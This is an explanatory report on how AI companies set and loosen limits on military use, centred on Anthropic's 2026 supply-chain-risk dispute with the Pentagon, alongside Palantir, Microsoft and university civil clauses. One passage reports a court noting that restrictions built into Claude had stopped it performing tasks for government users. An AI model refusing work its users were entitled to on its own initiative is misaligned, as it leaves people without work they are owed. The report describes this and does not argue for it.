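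Anthropic's first announced exception for governments, in June 2024, allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples included combating human trafficking and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to have time to prevent a conflict. That November it began offering Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. In 2024 the armed forces started using Claude in connection with military operations, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

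Anthropic widened the exceptions over time. In 2024 it still banned malicious cyber operations, but by January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In negotiations over a new deployment, it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which software selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

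Those two limits still allowed a great deal of military use. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that the armed forces used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran. The Pentagon also used it in the Maven system, and neither limit covered software that proposes targets for a person to approve. Amodei (2026) said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that, as far as the company knew, the two limits had not held back the armed forces' adoption of its models.

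### The 2026 dispute with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term in all the department's AI contracts. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, the government would either declare the company a supply chain risk, barring it from defence systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

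Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", Common Dreams reported. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Parnell also said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

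Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave two reasons for doubting that the military could rely on Claude. He said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the department called to ask in real time, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use during an operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may turn down government business but creates uncertainty for the armed forces if it keeps control over lawful uses of a tool they depend on.

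Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He said current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, although such weapons might eventually prove vital to national defence. His objection to them would therefore weaken as models improved. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make these weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Better models would do this more effectively, which would strengthen his objection.

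Parnell and Amodei could both be right about the law, because some forms of mass surveillance are illegal while buying data is often legal. A contract for "all lawful uses" would allow any mass surveillance that is legal. The Pentagon might have refused the limits only because accepting one company's restrictions would encourage others to ask for their own, so its refusal doesn't prove that it planned such surveillance.

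On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, said the right response would have been to cancel the contract and walk away, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Even after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

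OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon shortly after the break. Duffy reports in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI claimed to have secured every safety term Anthropic had wanted and more. But the wording OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes and restricted autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. After criticism, the company added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud and run its own safety checks, which would give it more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. In a memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor, and outsiders cannot check how well those arrangements work on classified systems.

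### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It found that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own models. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access deployed systems, which left "trust" as the only concern specific to the company.

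The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed about the other law on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. It noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The wording of the laws also differs, since the law at issue in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the one at issue in Washington covers "any person" who might manipulate a product.

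*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judges in Washington split 2–1 and that the Pentagon may continue to exclude Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

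The Pentagon began replacing Claude before the courts had finished. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that about 90% of classified work had moved to other companies' models by September, including all the work on Maven. He said that some users preferred OpenAI's models and found those from Elon Musk's xAI faster. Anthropic's limits had restricted only the Pentagon's use of Claude, not its use of AI in general.

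This counts against the trust-building claim. Anthropic had a security clearance, a large contract and, by its own account, only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. None of this protected its limits once the Pentagon objected to them. Some cooperation survived the dispute. In April 2026 Anthropic held talks with the White House about Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model. As with the disaster charter for satellites, the two sides could work together on a shared problem without settling their larger disagreement.

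### What the sequences suggest

| Date | Company | Government uses it accepted | Uses it ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | Cybersecurity, training, search and rescue | Weapons and surveillance that violates international norms |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Cyber defence and help for veterans, as examples | Developing weapons and harming people |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Analysis of foreign intelligence | Weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations |
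| February 2025 | Google | No separate list | No named use |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection as well | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control |

All three companies loosened their limits, which looks like the series of small changes that Volokh described. But xAI, founded in 2023, had no similar period of restricted military work, and in July 2025 it received a Pentagon contract with the same $200 million maximum as the other three. The Pentagon did not require a gradual start, though one may have made military work easier for OpenAI or Anthropic to accept.

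The change in what people argued about is better evidence of normalisation. In 2018 Google's staff objected to software that identified objects in drone video. By 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed on uses that went much further, and were arguing about weapons with no human involvement. Some people still object to the earlier uses, but the supplier and the buyer no longer disputed them. The war in Ukraine and competition with China could explain much of that shift.

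The Pentagon also expected companies to justify any limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had "never raised" its concerns. This resembles the test for a norm in *Technohybridism*, although a norm that a minister writes into every contract doesn't arise simply from people getting used to a practice. The change is clearer in office work, where Vincent quotes an official who told staff not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once. People in that team have to justify not using AI, so using it has become normal there. Similar evidence from targeting staff would be needed to show that the habit had spread to the use of force.

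### The humanitarian halo

Aid work may help a company even if it doesn't lead to a military contract. Patel and Bennett (2026) argue in *The 'Humanitarian Halo' When Tech Sells One Stack for Aid and War* that technology companies sell the same core software to aid agencies and armed forces, then point to the aid work when critics object to the military work. Their main example is Palantir and its partnership with the World Food Programme, and another is Planet Labs.

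The partnership, announced in February 2019, was worth $45 million over five years. Palantir's software would combine the agency's data on food stocks, prices and transport so that staff could plan deliveries. The agency said that an earlier project with the company had saved it more than $30 million. More than 60 organisations and individuals signed an open letter objecting to the deal, partly because of Palantir's work for intelligence and immigration agencies.

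The agency replied that it would keep control of its data and that Palantir could not use the data for its own commercial purposes. Palantir says more generally that it sells software and doesn't collect or sell its customers' data. These answers address the fear that an intelligence agency could obtain the names of hungry people, but not Patel and Bennett's main concerns, which are reputation and dependence. Patel and Bennett themselves say there is no proof that the agency's logistics staff were "secretly creating a targeting pipeline".

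Palantir is a poor example of a benign first application, because it had worked for the American military and intelligence agencies for years before 2019. It was founded in 2003 with early money from the CIA's investment fund. Privacy International's *What is Militarisation of Tech?* also describes its work on policing and migrant surveillance, and its access to NHS patient data during the Covid-19 pandemic. The company is open about its military work. In February 2025 its chief executive, Alex Karp, told investors that its purpose included scaring enemies and sometimes killing them.

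Nobody has measured whether the food agency's business made legislators, customers or recruits more lenient towards Palantir. The experiment by Aiken, Kagan and Page makes an effect on recruitment plausible. But the association with Palantir visibly harmed the aid side. The agency had to defend its choice of supplier, and Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution.

Patel and Bennett want aid agencies to make suppliers disclose their defence work, to ban security uses of aid data, and to secure the right to audit suppliers and the ability to leave them. Disclosure would have made little difference with Palantir, whose military customers were already well known. Audits would do more, because an agency could use them to check a supplier's promises about data. The ability to leave may be the hardest to secure. Michael called the Pentagon's dependence on a single AI model a mistake, and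 aid agencies have far less money than the Pentagon to pay for a change of supplier.

### The argument for working with armed forces

Companies that sell AI to armed forces argue that democracies need it to defend themselves. Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies against autocratic enemies, and Google gave a similar reason for revising its principles. A country that refused AI for intelligence or air defence could be at a serious disadvantage against an enemy that used it, which is a strong argument for selling some military AI to democracies. Companies still have to decide which uses to allow, since mass surveillance, for example, might help an intelligence agency but would weaken the democracy the agency is meant to protect.

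A second argument is that a company has to work with an army to influence how the army uses AI. Anthropic's record supports this up to a point. Its two limits were part of its terms for military work from the start, and its refusal to drop them set off a public debate about surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI then wanted to show that it had secured similar protections, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

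But a supplier's influence depends on how hard it is to replace. Taiwan could not easily replace American nuclear fuel in the 1970s, whereas the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in about six months. The Pentagon's policy of using several companies' models will make the next refusal easier to work around. A limit would be much stronger if all the leading companies insisted on it, or if Congress made it law, because the Pentagon could not then avoid it by changing suppliers.

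### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft enforced a limit against a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped prepare air strikes in Gaza. Cloud storage is even more general-purpose than a language model, and companies and hospitals use the same service.

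Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said a review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including on cybersecurity.

Under its usage policy, Microsoft therefore withdrew a service that a military unit wanted, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the trust-building claim. But it enforced the policy late and only with outside help. The unit had been using the system since 2022, and in May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith explained that the company does not look at customers' content, so it had to rely on its own business records. Not looking at content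 protects ordinary customers' privacy but makes misuse hard to detect.

The unit may have lost little, because it had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article, according to the Guardian. The newspaper's sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped its own part in the surveillance but could not make the unit delete the recordings.

### Universities that refuse military research

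Some research institutions refuse all military research, so they don't have to judge each military use separately. A civil clause is a commitment to do research only for civilian and peaceful purposes. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) traces the German clauses to the founding of the Technical University of Berlin in 1946, after an older university in the city had contributed to Hitler's war effort. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has a similar rule in its 1954 founding convention, which requires it to have "no concern with work for military requirements".

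These clauses face opposition too. In 2024 the European Commission called for more research with both civilian and military aims, and an expert commission that advises the German government proposed ending the separation between civilian and military research. Bavaria banned civil clauses at its public universities the same year. In June 2024 the directors of DESY, a German accelerator laboratory, opened a discussion about allowing military research, and opponents started a petition. Altmann and colleagues, who support civil clauses, fear that institutions will drop them to get defence money as civilian budgets shrink.

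In Japan, such a commitment held for a time. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, rejected research for war in 1950 and again in 1967. In 2015 the defence ministry began offering money directly to university researchers, and in 2017 the council reaffirmed its position. University applications for the money fell from 58 in 2015 to 12 in 2018, but had risen to a record 123 by 2025. The council's statements were not binding. The government had also greatly increased the money on offer, and Japan had grown more worried about China and North Korea.

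A civil clause would also stop a university from taking a defence ministry's money for relief work such as flood mapping, even if the maps would save lives. In return, the university would not have to predict what the ministry might later do with the software. However, the clause covers only the university's own work, and most civilian research is public. Researchers at the University of Freiburg published U-Net, the medical-imaging design behind the Mariupol damage models, and a ban on military research there would not have stopped an army from using it.
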